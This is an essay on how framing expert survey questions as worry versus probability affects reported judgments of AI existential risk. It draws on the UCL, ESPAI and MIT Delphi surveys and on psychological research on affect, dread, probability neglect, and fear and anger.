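# Does asking about fear rather than probability change expert judgments of AI risk?

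## What worry questions and probability questions ask

Surveys of experts about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly use two kinds of question. A worry question asks what the respondent fears, worries about or finds concerning. A probability question asks how likely a stated outcome is, usually as a percentage. The answers seem to disagree, above all about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by a team at University College London (UCL), in which about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which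 the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with human extinction as the example.

These two figures are not directly comparable. The 3% is the share of respondents who put a particular risk ahead of all others, while the 5% is the median of the probabilities that respondents gave. A researcher can give extinction a 5% or 20% chance and still worry more about misinformation. The ESPAI answers also varied widely, with 58% of respondents giving extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance and 38% giving them at least 10%. The 5% is also conditional, because Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The UCL question did not include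 this assumption.

People on both sides have still read one kind of answer as if it were the other. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, took the 3% to suggest that they are not, but a researcher can be concerned about a risk without ranking it first. Grace, in *FAQ*, a 2025 post defending ESPAI's methods, treated the probability answers as disproof of the idea that nobody in AI worries about existential risk, but a person can state a 5% chance without worrying about it. O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability questions altogether, arguing that such questions imply that researchers have privileged access to the future, and mask the uncertainty and diversity that are normal in science.

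### Affect, fear, worry, concern and dread

Affect is a feeling that something is good or bad. It is often faint and quick, like the slight recoil many people feel at the words "toxic waste" before they think about any particular dump. Fear is a full emotion that is stronger, is directed at a threat, and usually comes with bodily signs such as a racing heart. A phrase like "rogue AI" can cause brief, faint negative affect in someone who feels no fear.

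Worry consists largely of thinking. *Psychometric Properties of the Climate Change Worry Scale* quotes Borkovec and colleagues' definition of worry as "a chain of thoughts and images, negatively affect-laden and relatively uncontrollable". They describe it as an attempt to solve a problem mentally when the outcome is uncertain and could be bad, and as closely related to fear. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (2026) adds a condition from the appraisal theory of emotion: people worry when they judge a situation important and potentially harmful and are unsure whether they can cope with it. This matters for AI surveys because probability questions don't measure whether respondents think they can cope. A researcher who can think of something to do about deepfakes but nothing to do about extinction might well spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

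Anxiety is broader than worry. According to *Reliability generalization meta-analysis of the Climate Change Worry Scale* (2025), anxiety includes nervousness, poor concentration, nausea and disturbed sleep, whereas worry refers to the thoughts. Concern is less emotional than either. *Anxiety and Worry about Six Categories of Climate Change Impacts* defines concern about climate change as the extent to which a person thinks it important and cares about it, which makes concern partly a judgment. Dread ordinarily means strong fear of something to come, but in risk research it refers to a group of perceived traits of a hazard (uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary) that people tend to rate together. Someone can therefore rate a hazard high on dread while feeling little emotion about it.

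These distinctions are less clear in practice. A scoping review of *climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults* (2026) found that researchers define the terms inconsistently and that the terms overlap. A respondent asked about "worries" in a questionnaire may report a fear, a recurring thought or a professional annoyance. About 5% of the UCL responses named hype about AI, which sounds more like a professional annoyance.

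How much people worry about something can differ from how badly they expect it to turn out. *Expected climate change consequences and their role in explaining individual risk judgments* draws on surveys in France, Germany, Norway and the UK. In France, 42% of respondents were very or extremely worried about climate change, compared with 30% in Germany. Yet slightly more Germans (79%) than French (75%) expected its effects on their own country to be mostly or entirely negative. Across some 3,800 respondents, the correlation between the two measures was 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. Translation may explain part of the national difference, since the words for "worried" may not be equally strong in French and German. Still, a correlation of 0.30 is low enough that many people could expect bad effects without much worry, or the reverse.

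### The wordings side by side

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The study uses the 24 risk categories of the AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the exact wording of ESPAI's extinction questions, which came in three versions. Each respondent saw only one.

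| Survey | Question | Form of the answer | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, O’Donovan and colleagues | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | Free text | None stated |
| ESPAI, Grace and colleagues | How much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves (the authors' paraphrase) | Four steps, from no concern to extreme concern | Next thirty years |
| MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues | Which "three domains of AI risk" the expert is "most concerned about" | Three choices from a list of 24 | 2025 to 2030 |
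| ESPAI, Grace and colleagues | How positive or negative the overall impact of high-level machine intelligence will be | Percentages for five outcomes, adding to 100 | "In the long run" |
| ESPAI, AI Impacts | "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" or similar disempowerment? | A percentage | None in two versions, 100 years in the third |

The median answer was 10% for the extinction question about human inability to control future AI systems and 5% for the other two extinction questions.

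The second row uses the verb "deserves", so respondents judge how much concern a scenario warrants, which they can do without feeling concerned. An engineer can calmly decide that a cracked dam deserves extreme concern, and a nervous flyer can accept that flying deserves very little. Grace and colleagues add that a respondent might find a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, likely, or both, and that their data cannot separate these reasons. The Delphi wording, "most concerned about", comes closer to asking how the expert feels, and "worries you" comes closer still.

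None of the three teams set out to make respondents afraid. The wordings contain no victims' stories or vivid accounts of disaster, although a few of the ESPAI scenarios, such as AI helping dangerous groups make engineered viruses, are grim even in a single line. Karanam wrote that the UCL team had asked researchers what "keeps them up at night", which sounds more emotional than the question on the form. These surveys can therefore show, at most, the effect of asking people about a feeling, which may be much weaker than the effect of having that feeling.

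### What changes when one question replaces the other

Elicitation is the whole procedure a researcher uses to get a judgment from a person, including the wording, answer format, order and instructions. Replacing a worry question with a probability question usually changes several of these at once. The obvious change is that respondents are asked to make a judgment about the world instead of reporting their own feelings.

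The two kinds of question also treat severity, the harm an outcome would do if it happened, differently. A probability question specifies the severity, so respondents judge only the chance. Their estimates can be far higher when the threshold for harm is lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The panel and year differ from ESPAI's, but the lower threshold probably accounts for much of the difference from ESPAI's 5%. A worry question leaves respondents to weigh severity against chance themselves, without instructions. Saeri and colleagues took a middle course in another part of their study, where experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

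The answer format, such as free text, a list or a percentage, affects what respondents report. With free text, they tend to give whatever comes to mind first, and researchers must then sort the replies into categories they devise. A list reminds respondents of risks they might have forgotten. A percentage lets them report a small chance of something terrible, which a single text box leaves no room for.

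The results also depend heavily on whether respondents name one risk or rate each in turn. If each person may name only one, a risk that everybody ranks second gets no votes, even though the same people could all give it "extreme concern" on a rating scale. For each of the eleven scenarios in ESPAI, more than 30% of respondents found substantial or extreme concern appropriate, and 86% did so for the spread of false information. In the UCL survey, the most common answer, malicious use, appeared in only 11% of responses. The number of choices also affects the percentages. If every expert in the Delphi study uses all three choices, the average risk on the list of 24 gets votes from 12.5% of them, whatever their opinions. With one choice each, it would get about 4%.

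The questions also differ in time horizon. A researcher who expects dangerous machines in the 2060s has no reason to put extinction among the top concerns for 2025 to 2030, but can still give it a 5% chance in the long run. The samples often differ too. The UCL team contacted AI preprint authors in the summer of 2024, and AI Impacts contacted authors at six leading venues in the autumn of 2023. The Delphi panel, which received its first questionnaire in September 2025, consisted of people with a professional record in AI risk or governance.

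### An invented example

Suppose 100 researchers hold identical beliefs. (The numbers here are invented.) Each thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will cause serious misinformation and a 5% chance that it will cause human extinction. A survey team asks each of them to name one main worry.

Suppose 100 researchers each put the chance of harm from misinformation at 90% and the chance of extinction at 5%. If they all name the likelier risk as their main worry, nobody names extinction. If they instead multiply chance by harm, counting misinformation as 1 unit of harm and extinction as 1,000, misinformation scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, extinction scores 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, and all 100 name extinction. If three multiply and the other 97 go by likelihood, 3% name extinction, but a second survey asking the same people for probabilities would still find a median of 5% for extinction. Depending on how many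 people follow each rule, the share naming extinction can be anywhere from 0 to 100% without any change in the probabilities they give.

Extinction has the larger expected harm if a researcher considers it more than 18 times as bad as misinformation (0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18), a threshold far below the multiplier of 1,000. Few people would put the ratio lower than 18. So a real respondent who accepts these probabilities and still names misinformation is probably not multiplying chance by harm.

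Inferring probabilities from worries is also unreliable. Researchers who name the most likely harm as their worry will choose misinformation whether they give extinction a 5% chance, a 40% chance or one in a million, so a low share of researchers worried about extinction is compatible with almost any belief about its probability. Feeling could still affect which rule a person follows, or how much weight extinction gets when they multiply probability by severity. But a gap like the one between the two surveys can arise without any such effect.

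### What indirect evidence can show

A direct test would randomly assign AI experts to answer either a worry question or a probability question, with the same risks, period and answer format. For instance, one group could rank a list of risks by how much each worries them, while the other ranks the same list by how likely each risk is. We have found no such experiment on AI experts.

Experiments on the public can show whether feeling changes how people judge a risk, but the participants lack technical knowledge and the hazards are often unrelated to AI. Studies of experts in other fields offer some evidence on whether training protects against this influence. Wording experiments in AI surveys randomly assign AI researchers to different versions of a question, so they can show how much the wording alone changes answers. In ESPAI, however, the alternative wordings for extinction are all probability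 questions, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of feeling. When a survey asks the same experts both worry and probability questions, the format and time horizon usually differ between the two. When comparing separate surveys, including the 3% and 5% results, the sample, wording, format and time horizon can all differ at once, so we cannot tell how much each contributes to the gap.

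## How feelings could change a risk judgment

Psychologists have proposed several ways feelings could alter a judgment of risk, which differ in what triggers the feeling and which answers it affects. If feelings alter only what people worry about, a probability question avoids their influence. If they also alter people's probability estimates, they affect answers to both kinds of question, and comparing those answers won't reveal how strong the effect is.

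### The affect heuristic

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person answers a hard question about something by answering an easier one, how they feel about it. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) propose in *The affect heuristic* that experience attaches good or bad feelings to people's mental images, which can be words and ideas as well as pictures. When someone judges a technology, the feelings attached to it combine into an overall impression, which the person uses as a cue. This is quicker than weighing pros and cons, so we would expect people to rely on it most when the judgment is complex, as it is when a survey asks for the chance that AI will cause human extinction.

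A person's overall feeling about a technology can shape their judgments of both its risks and its benefits. Someone who likes nuclear power will tend to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and someone who dislikes it will tend to do the reverse. Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2004) point out in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* that risk and benefit tend to rise together in the world but move in opposite directions in people's judgments. Experimenters have also lowered people's judgments of a technology's risk by telling them only about its benefits. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. Reasoning could also explain this relationship, since a person might think that competent engineers build reactors that are both productive and safe, and so infer low risk from high benefit.

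Applied to AI, the theory predicts that researchers who like their field will worry less about it, give lower probabilities of disaster and expect larger benefits. It does not, by itself, predict a gap between worry and probability answers, because liking the field should lower both. The ESPAI question about long-run impact is a poor test of the predicted link between larger expected benefits and lower probabilities of disaster. Its percentages had to add up to 100, so anyone who gave more to the good outcomes had less left for the bad ones, whatever they felt.

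A gap could still arise if some parts of a risk are easier to have a feeling about than others. Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky asked people to evaluate two gambles, one with 29 chances in 36 of winning $2 and the other with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9. When people rated attractiveness from 0 to 20, the $2 gamble typically scored higher, at 13.2 to 7.5. When they put a price on each gamble, the order reversed, with $1.25 for the $2 gamble and $2.11 for the $9 one. Slovic and Tversky first attributed the reversal to the form of the answer, since a price is in dollars and so draws attention to the dollars at stake. Slovic and colleagues now think feeling also plays a part, because anyone can tell that 29 chances in 36 is good, but it is hard to feel anything in particular about $9 without something to compare it with. In a follow-up, adding a possible loss of five cents made the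 $9 gamble slightly worse but raised its average rating from 9.4 to 14.9, apparently because $9 looks large beside five cents.

The same could happen with AI risks. Extinction is obviously terrible, but few people have any feeling for whether 5% is a large or a small chance of it. If a question about worry makes people rely on whichever of these they have a feeling for, the outcome will affect their answers more than the percentage. This can happen without fear, as it did with the five-cent loss.

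### Risk as feelings

Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, distinguish emotions that people expect to have later, such as regret over a lost bet, from emotions they have now, while thinking about the risk. Standard theories of decision can count expected regret as one more bad consequence, but present fear is harder for them to include.

Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people react to a risk in two ways at once. They assess it, based mainly on how likely and how bad the outcomes are, and they have an immediate feeling about it. Each reaction influences the other, but the feeling also depends on things that have little effect on the assessment, such as how vividly the person can picture the outcome, how soon it might come, and whether they have lived through something similar. The two reactions can therefore diverge, as they do in people who are terrified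 of flying even though they know crashes are rare. In the researchers' view, the feeling often determines what people do when this happens.

Vividness matters because the feeling is largely a response to a mental picture. The psychologists Nisbett and Ross illustrate this with two descriptions of the same death. Readers react more strongly to learning that a truck rolled onto Jack's car and crushed his skull than to learning that he "sustained fatal injuries in an auto accident."

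Mental pictures also explain why feelings change little with probability. A person who imagines winning the lottery pictures much the same thing whether the chance is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that fear may depend more on whether an outcome is possible than on how probable it is. A rise from zero to 1% creates a new worry, so it affects fear much more than a rise from 49% to 50%. In one study they cite, the odds had a statistically detectable effect on the price people would pay for an investment but not on the worry they expected to feel while waiting for the result. This fits the theory, though Loewenstein and colleagues do not report a test of whether the two effects differed.

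Fear also tends to grow as a threatening event approaches, even if the person's estimate of its probability and severity stays the same. In one experiment, people told to expect an electric shock in 12 minutes had lower heart rates than people told to expect it in three or six. AI surveys cover years or decades, so applying this finding to them takes some extrapolation. If the effect holds over such periods, a researcher who expects dangerous machines in 2030 would tend to worry more than one who expects them in 2070, even if both give extinction a 5% chance. But the first researcher could also have a reason to worry more, such as expecting to be alive at the time.

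The theory is mainly about behavior, such as slamming on the brakes or refusing to board a plane, and filling in a questionnaire is much calmer. Loewenstein and colleagues expect mild emotions mostly to inform judgment, and expect feelings to conflict openly with assessments mainly when emotions are intense. The theory still gives a clear reason to expect a gap in AI surveys, because a question about worry measures the feeling, while a question about probability measures more of the assessment.

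### How researchers found dread and unfamiliarity

The technical sense of "dread" comes from risk research that began with ratings. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power, on nine characteristics. These included whether the risk was voluntary, controllable and new, and whether it killed people one at a time or in large numbers. Nuclear power scored at or near the undesirable extreme on many of them.

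Many of these characteristics went together. Hazards that people rated as uncontrollable also tended to get high ratings for being catastrophic and fatal. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such groups, which works roughly as follows:

1. Average the participants' ratings, so that each hazard has one score for each characteristic.
2. Calculate how strongly each pair of characteristics is correlated across the hazards.
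3. Replace characteristics that rise and fall together with a single weighted score, called a factor.

Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* described two main factors that emerged from this work. The dread factor combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences, involuntary exposure and the feeling of dread itself. Hazards score high on the other factor, unknown risk, when they are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. The public tended to see hazards high on dread as riskier and to want stricter regulation of them.

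This is weaker evidence that feelings influenced the ratings than the word "dread" suggests. Factor analysis shows which ratings are correlated, but not whether an emotion produced them. Only one characteristic in the dread factor is a feeling, and the others describe the hazard. Slovic and colleagues later interpreted the early studies as evidence of "risk as feelings", but the ratings would look much the same if people's idea of risk simply included more than the expected number of deaths.

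The dread factor also overlaps with severity, since "catastrophic" and "fatal" describe how bad an outcome is. In a 1993 study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, Holtgrave and Weber tried to separate the two. They used probabilities and outcomes to predict people's risk ratings for financial, health and safety hazards, and their predictions improved when they added the dread characteristics. So dread seems to reflect something that probability and severity don't, but it could as easily be a value, such as a dislike of imposed risks, as an emotion.

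Human extinction caused by AI would presumably score near the top on both factors. It would be fatal, catastrophic and involuntary, and in the usual scenarios nobody could control it. It would also be new, with effects that nobody can yet observe. Misinformation is involuntary too, but people see it every day and it rarely kills anyone directly.

### Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect*, an essay on emotion and the law, that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and give too little thought to how likely it is. For example, a cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900. Someone who would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of that loss is treating the two risks as equal, though the first is a hundred times as likely. Sunstein thinks people still give probability some weight when emotions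 are strong, but much less than they should. His main evidence is an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock or a $20 penalty at different odds.

Probability neglect can also make people worry too little. Sunstein describes people as sorting risks into "safe" and "unsafe", so that a risk below some threshold gets no attention and a slightly larger one gets a great deal. Many people will pay almost nothing to insure against an unlikely disaster if its risk is below the threshold, and far more than the insurance is worth if it is above. In his New Republic article *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he therefore recommends reminding people of real disasters when they are neglecting a danger. If AI researchers think this way, they should split into a group that dismisses the risk of extinction and a group that takes it very seriously, with few people in between.

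A person can neglect probability without any strong emotion. Sunstein cites a study in which people offered, on average, the same insurance premium for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one risk, and most people have no idea whether 1 in 100,000 is a large risk. So if AI researchers' worry did not vary with the probabilities they gave, unfamiliarity with small numbers could be the cause.

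The idea also applies less easily to AI than to many of Sunstein's examples. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) begin by observing that most terrible events are very unlikely, so fear of them leads to overreaction. ESPAI's median of 5% is 5,000 times as high as 1 in 100,000. Someone who believes the 5% figure and worries a great deal about extinction may be paying close attention to probability. A critic would have to dispute that figure to argue that they are overreacting.

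Sunstein accepts, as an exception, that it may be sensible to focus on the worst case when people cannot assign probabilities at all. If O'Donovan and colleagues are right that probabilities mask how uncertain the future of AI is, a researcher who worries about the worst outcome without estimating its chance may be doing what Sunstein allows.

### Why fear and anger might have opposite effects

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, argue that two bad feelings can push a risk estimate in opposite directions, so it is too simple to treat feelings as just good or bad, as the theories so far mostly do. They start from the judgments that accompany each emotion. A frightened person feels uncertain about what will happen and sees events as beyond anyone's control. An angry person feels sure about what happened and sees it as something that other people did and could have done differently.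 The emotion then inclines the person to see new, unrelated events in the same way. Fear should therefore raise estimates of risk, while anger should lower them.

In a small first test, they measured how prone 97 undergraduates were to fear and to anger, then asked them to estimate how many Americans die each year from causes such as strokes and floods. More fearful students gave higher estimates and angrier students gave lower ones, once the analysis allowed for the overlap between the two traits. Because the study measured students' existing temperaments, it could not show that the emotions caused the difference. Their follow-up, *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), found the same pattern when the experimenters induced the emotions. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman later repeated three of its experiments with 780 Americans. The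 reviewing service Peer Community in Registered Reports described the results as "mixed evidence" for the theory.

If the theory is right, asking about "worries" could affect researchers differently. A researcher who thinks of a machine that nobody can stop may become slightly afraid, which should raise their estimate if a probability question comes next. Another who thinks of companies releasing products carelessly may become angry, which should lower theirs. The average across all respondents could then show no change even though feeling had affected many of them.

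Such effects may be weak among experts. Lerner and Keltner propose that emotions from an unrelated source lose their influence when people monitor how they are reaching a judgment, and they cite studies in which people who expected to justify their answers were less affected. A researcher who stops to work out a percentage may do some of this monitoring, but respondents to an anonymous survey do not have to justify their number.

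### Competing predictions about AI

Suppose a group of AI researchers ranks a list of risks by probability, and a similar group ranks the same list by worry. The work on dread suggests that extinction would rank higher by worry than by probability, because it has nearly every trait that makes a hazard dreaded. Insensitivity to probability suggests the same, because if a 5% chance produces nearly as much worry as a 90% chance, a disaster's low probability does little to lower its place on the worry list.

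Vividness, closeness and personal experience should instead raise worry about present harms. A researcher may have recently seen a deepfake and may know somebody who fell for one, while nobody has experienced human extinction and the people who expect it mostly expect it later. But a film can help a researcher picture extinction vividly, so even this prediction depends on which images come to mind.

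Extinction may also be too large to produce a feeling in proportion to its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in a 2008 chapter that human emotion cannot grow in step with the number of victims, so the deaths of billions do not feel billions of times as bad as one death. The chapter was an early attempt to apply research on cognitive biases to judgments of global risks. He added that people who would never hurt a child sometimes discuss the end of humanity as if it were a philosophical puzzle. This last point was a personal observation without experimental support, but it could explain why a researcher might give extinction a substantial probability and feel very little about it.

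Together, the theories predict that the two lists will differ but not which risks will rank higher on the worry list, so they are too easy to confirm. Dread could explain a higher rank for extinction, and vividness could explain one for misinformation. A proper test would first ask researchers how vividly they can picture each risk, how soon they expect it and how much control anyone would have over it. The experimenters could then check which of these traits predict worry among researchers who agree about a risk's probability and severity.

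That comparison has to account for severity, since extinction could rank higher on the worry list than on the probability list simply because respondents considered how bad it would be. Dread would be part of the explanation only if extinction rose by more than its severity warrants. It would be more informative if present harms ranked even higher on the worry list than on the probability list, because most people consider extinction far worse, so severity could not easily explain the result. Present harms might worry researchers more because they are vivid or close, or because researchers think they can do something about them.

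### Is the feeling a mistake?

Sunstein thinks strong emotion mainly causes errors in judging risk. If people would pay nearly as much to avoid a 1% chance of harm as a 99% chance, they are not thinking clearly, and a government that follows their fears will waste money on small dangers while neglecting large ones. He says that experts, unlike the public, tend to look at the number of lives at stake and therefore attend to probability.

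Slovic has long been more sympathetic to the public. In the 1987 article, Slovic argued that ordinary people's broader idea of risk reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments tend to leave out, such as whether people agreed to a risk and whether those who bear it also get the benefits. Neither is a matter of probability. The philosopher Sabine Roeser goes further and treats emotions as a source of moral knowledge. In Roeser's view, people can notice through indignation that someone has imposed a risk unfairly, which a purely numerical assessment may miss.

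The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sunstein allows that ordinary people sometimes care, rationally, about values that experts disregard. Slovic and colleagues accept that feelings can mislead, for instance when advertisers manipulate them, but they reject the idea that good decisions would be free of feeling. They draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's work with patients whose brain damage had impaired their ability to feel but left their intelligence intact. In a card game, these patients kept returning to decks that paid well but occasionally brought ruinous losses. Healthy players learned to avoid those decks, and their skin showed signs of arousal before they drew a risky card.

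Loewenstein and colleagues add that the outcome depends on how the experimenters arrange the cards. If the risky decks had paid more in the long run, fear would have kept the healthy players away from them and the patients would have won more. The healthy players' feelings were useful because they had developed through repeated losses. Researchers can develop similar feelings about software bugs or misleading chatbots, which they encounter repeatedly. They have no such experience with extinction, so a strong feeling about its probability deserves less trust than a programmer's bad feeling about a piece of code.

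Worry can reflect severity, which limits what both sides can conclude from answers to a worry question. In the earlier example, with a 90% chance of misinformation and a 5% chance of extinction, a researcher who worries more about extinction need not be neglecting probability. To show neglect, one would have to lower the probability and see whether the worry stays the same, and even that may not be enough. Suppose the researcher's estimate for extinction falls to 0.05%. If extinction is 1,000 times as bad as misinformation, its expected harm is now 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, below the 0.9 for misinformation, so misinformation should become the main worry. If extinction is a million times as bad, its expected harm is 500, so it should remain the main worry. Whether the researcher is neglecting probability therefore depends on how bad they think extinction would be, which the worry questions in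 the AI surveys don't measure.

Severity is also a problem for Slovic and Roeser. A researcher who worries greatly about extinction might be indignant that a few companies are taking the risk without asking anyone, but might equally just believe that everyone dying would be very bad. Evidence for Slovic and Roeser's view would have to come from comparing risks that are equally likely and equally harmful, and differ only in whether the people exposed had agreed to them. Greater worry about the risks people hadn't agreed to would mean that feeling was tracking a value. But if worry rose because the survey described the same deaths in more gruesome detail, neither side could easily call that information.

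Their defense of feeling is also much more convincing for worry than for estimates of probability. It makes sense to worry more about a danger that someone has imposed unfairly, but the unfairness is no reason to think the danger more likely. If indignation raises a researcher's estimate of extinction from 5% to 10% without new evidence, the estimate has become worse, even if the indignation is justified.

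## Experiments and surveys on worry and probability among the public

Psychologists have tested whether feelings change people's judgments of risk, mostly on students and other members of the public. A feeling can change the level of the answers, as when fear makes a person think every danger is more likely. It can also change the ranking, so that a different danger comes first. Either can happen without the other. For example, if fear doubled a person's worry about every AI risk on a list, the ranking would stay the same. ESPAI's median of 5% is a level, while the 3% in the UCL survey depends on how researchers rank extinction against everything else, so an experiment that helps explain one figure may not help explain the other.

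### Time pressure and one-sided information

If people judge a technology by how they feel about it, they should rely on those feelings more when they have little time to think. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* with 54 first-year psychology students in Western Australia. The students rated 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and air travel, on seven-point scales for their risk and their benefit to Australian society. Twenty-eight students, chosen at random, had about five seconds for each rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep if they were late. The other 26 had no time limit.

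For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between how risky and how beneficial the students thought it was. A correlation of −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, and 0 would be no relationship. The average across the items was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. The difference was largest for alcohol, with correlations of −0.71 for the hurried students and 0.07 for the others. Hurried students who considered alcohol riskier tended to see much less benefit in it, while among students with time to think, perceived risk and benefit were almost unrelated.

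Time pressure seems to have affected the correlations between ratings more than the ratings themselves. Cigarettes, the riskiest item, scored 6.22 for risk with time pressure and 6.33 without it, while solar power scored 1.68 with it and 1.55 without. The groups were small, though, and time pressure is an indirect way to increase the role of feeling, since it cuts short every other kind of thought.

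In a second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each technology and rated it again. The low-risk text on nuclear power, for example, described the industry's safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Its readers lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

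Many individual students did not react this way. The texts moved the rating they were about in the intended direction in only half of the 657 trials (each trial was one student's ratings of one technology). When they did, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts in 45% of trials, stayed the same in 31%, and moved the opposite way in 23%.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić and colleagues repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. The table shows the average change in the rating that each text did not mention.

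| What the text told readers | Rating it did not mention | Predicted change | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

The result therefore replicated except in the last row, where readers who learned that a technology had few benefits lowered their benefit ratings but did not think it riskier. Finucane and colleagues' own data had the same exception for nuclear power and food preservatives.

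It is less certain that feeling produces the effect, because neither team measured how the texts made people feel about the technologies. Efendić and colleagues say that a more cognitive process could also explain it. For instance, people may take "risky" to mean little more than "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case the two ratings partly measure the same thing.

Both experiments asked people how risky a technology is, not how worried they were or how probable an accident was. People could combine chance and harm as they liked, so a lower rating could mean that they now thought an accident less likely, less harmful or less objectionable. The experiments show that reading a paragraph of text can shift a vague risk rating by up to about one point out of ten, but they don't show that it would also shift a probability given as a percentage.

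### Fear and anger after September 11

Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, changed people's emotions and then asked them to estimate the risks of terrorism as percentages. Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2003) describe the procedure in detail in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center*. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, 973 Americans aged 13 to 88 took part from home through their televisions. They came from a panel that matched the national population on age, sex, race and education.

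The researchers randomly assigned each person to a fear, anger or sadness group. Respondents first wrote about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might feel the same. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. The fear group received a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, the anger group saw people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group saw a pregnant widow mourning her husband, who died in the World Trade Center.

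Everyone then estimated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that each of eight events would happen to them in the next 12 months, and did the same for the "average American". Three events were routine, such as catching the flu. The other five concerned terrorism and included being hurt in an attack, having trouble sleeping, traveling less and taking antibiotics for anthrax.

People in the fear condition gave higher estimates than people in the anger condition. Lerner and colleagues found the same pattern for emotions that respondents had before the experiment. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap. So feelings affect people's answers even on a percentage scale, at least when the feelings are recent and strong.

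Frightened people in the experiment gave higher estimates than angry people, but without a group in a neutral mood, it is unclear how much of the difference came from fear raising the estimates and how much from anger lowering them. Some of the events were also reactions to terrorism, such as trouble sleeping, and a frightened person who predicts these may well be right. That cannot explain the whole difference, because Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism* quotes Lerner as saying that the frightening stories also raised people's estimates of the chance of being hurt in an attack.

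The clips' effect on estimates is hard to explain by the information in them alone, without the emotion. A warning about anthrax gives people a reason to expect harm as well as an emotional reaction. But footage of people celebrating an attack also gives viewers a reason to expect more attacks, yet those who saw it gave lower estimates.

Evidence on whether the finding replicates is mixed. In a 2005 follow-up, the same team induced fear and anger again in part of the sample and got the same result. Lu and colleagues repeated Lerner and Keltner's earlier experiments and found the predicted effects on optimism in general, and for good and ambiguous events, but not for bad events. Human extinction is a bad event, so the part of the theory that matters most for AI surveys did not replicate. However, Lu and colleagues studied how prone people are to fear and anger, which is a weaker test than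 making people afraid two months after a massacre.

Respondents' estimates were very high whatever they felt. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reported that respondents saw, on average, a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them within a year, and a 48% chance for the average American. If "directly affect" means "hurt", as in the survey's own list of events, both numbers are far too high. Even 10,000 casualties would have been about 1 in 28,000 Americans. However, the 20% is an average, and Fischhoff and colleagues note that the answers to individual questions bunched toward the low end, so the typical respondent probably gave a lower figure. ESPAI's 5% is a median, which a minority of very high answers cannot pull up in this way.

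The 20% estimate for personal risk and the 48% estimate for the average American also contradict each other. Because the sample was representative, the average personal risk should equal the average American's risk. Asking about someone else more than doubled the answer without any change in mood, and people in hundreds of earlier studies have shown the same tendency to see themselves as safer than others. Changing whom a question is about can therefore greatly change the probability people give.

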